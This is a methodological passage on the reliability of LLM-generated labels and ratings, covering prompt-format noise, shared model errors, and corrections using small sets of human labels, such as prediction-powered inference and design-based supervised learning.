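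In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten questions about values, using 30 introductions in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. In 49 of 117 usable model-question pairs, the combined noise from wording and repeated runs was larger than the spread between models. This result can depend heavily on the decision to count tone as noise. A combative tone is arguably content, and a study that varied only punctuation might have found much less noise. Nguyen and Ahmad also added the two standard deviations instead of the variances, which overstates the combined noise by up to 41 per cent when the two sources are independent.

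Even when the population of formats is clearly defined, a sample of only a few formats gives a poor estimate of its variance. In Kishore's simulation, four prompts gave an estimate of 0.053 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten.

The models also assume that effects are independent and add up. Messing simulated several violations, including correlated effects and prompts of unequal variability, and the projected errors were off by at most 9 per cent. Real formats may break the assumptions in other ways. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes to the same prompt, the loss in accuracy depended on the order of the changes. Whether effects add up also depends on the scale. About 94 per cent of the replies in Messing's safety test were safe, and switching from probabilities to log-odds raised the share attributed to judge disagreement over particular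 replies from 44 to 87 per cent. The ranking of the main sources stayed the same, so advice about what to add first is more trustworthy than the percentages.

The most serious limitation of averaging over formats is that the result can be precise but wrong. In Messing's test on 50 politically sensitive replies, averaging over judges and temperatures matched the human majority 80 per cent of the time. It beat 73 per cent of the single configurations, but the best one reached 84 per cent. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into all the simulated models. The averaged ratings still had a reliability of 0.93 and agreed well with the human ratings, so the bias was not visible in either measure.

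Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found shared errors of this kind in real models. They had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with experts' ratings and with how much each teacher's pupils had learned. The models agreed with each other more than with the experts, and combining them made the match with pupils' learning worse. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15 per cent of the error, so averaging over more prompts could have done little about the rest.

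### What human labels add

A small set of human labels can measure the error that the average leaves behind. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines such a set with a much larger set of machine labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator as

estimate = λ · (mean machine label on the unlabeled texts) + mean of (human label − λ · machine label) on the labeled texts

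where λ sets how much weight the machine labels get. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the machine labels are biased, provided that both sets of texts are random samples from the same population.

Suppose a model marks 40 per cent of 10,000 articles as critical of the government. People label another 400, chosen at random, and mark 35 per cent as critical, while the model marks 42 per cent of the same 400. With λ = 1, the estimate is 40 + (35 − 42), or 33 per cent. If the model and the people disagree on 15 per cent of the 400 articles, the standard error is about 2.0 points. It would be 2.4 points with the 400 human labels alone, so adding the machine labels improves precision as much as roughly 190 more human labels would. With a well-chosen λ, the combined estimate is guaranteed to be at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered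 Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many labels a study needs.

This correction treats format noise much as calibration does, but it corrects an average. If the model labels both sets in the same format, the format's overall bias toward one label appears in both and cancels. The question-specific residual stays in the difference between human and machine labels. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that this difference determines the uncertainty from the labeled sample, so the residual widens the error bar without biasing the estimate. Two researchers using different formats would therefore both get unbiased estimates of the share, though one might need more human labels. The individual machine labels remain as wrong as before, and a correction measured in one format doesn't carry over to another.

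Researchers often use labels in a further analysis, such as a regression, where errors can create or hide a relationship. Messing cites *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which found that 31 per cent of conclusions from 2,361 hypothesis tests were wrong when the model, prompt or settings varied. That study describes design-based supervised learning, which uses human labels to correct these analyses. It works however biased the machine labels are, but the researcher must know each text's chance of getting a human label, and no text's chance may be zero, as it would be for harder articles if people labeled only the easy ones.

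Recent methods aim to make better use of each human label. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses past surveys to predict which questions will have the largest residuals and assigns more human respondents to them. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) keeps the model's probabilities for all labels instead of only the top label, which can make the corrected regression more precise. This may also help with format noise, because when the top two labels are nearly tied, a small shift can flip the label but barely changes the probabilities.

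Human labels are noisy too. In Messing's test on political replies, individual coders agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38, although the combined judgment of all nine had a reliability of 0.85. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses this problem. If the coders share a bias, an ordinary correction will move the estimate toward that bias.
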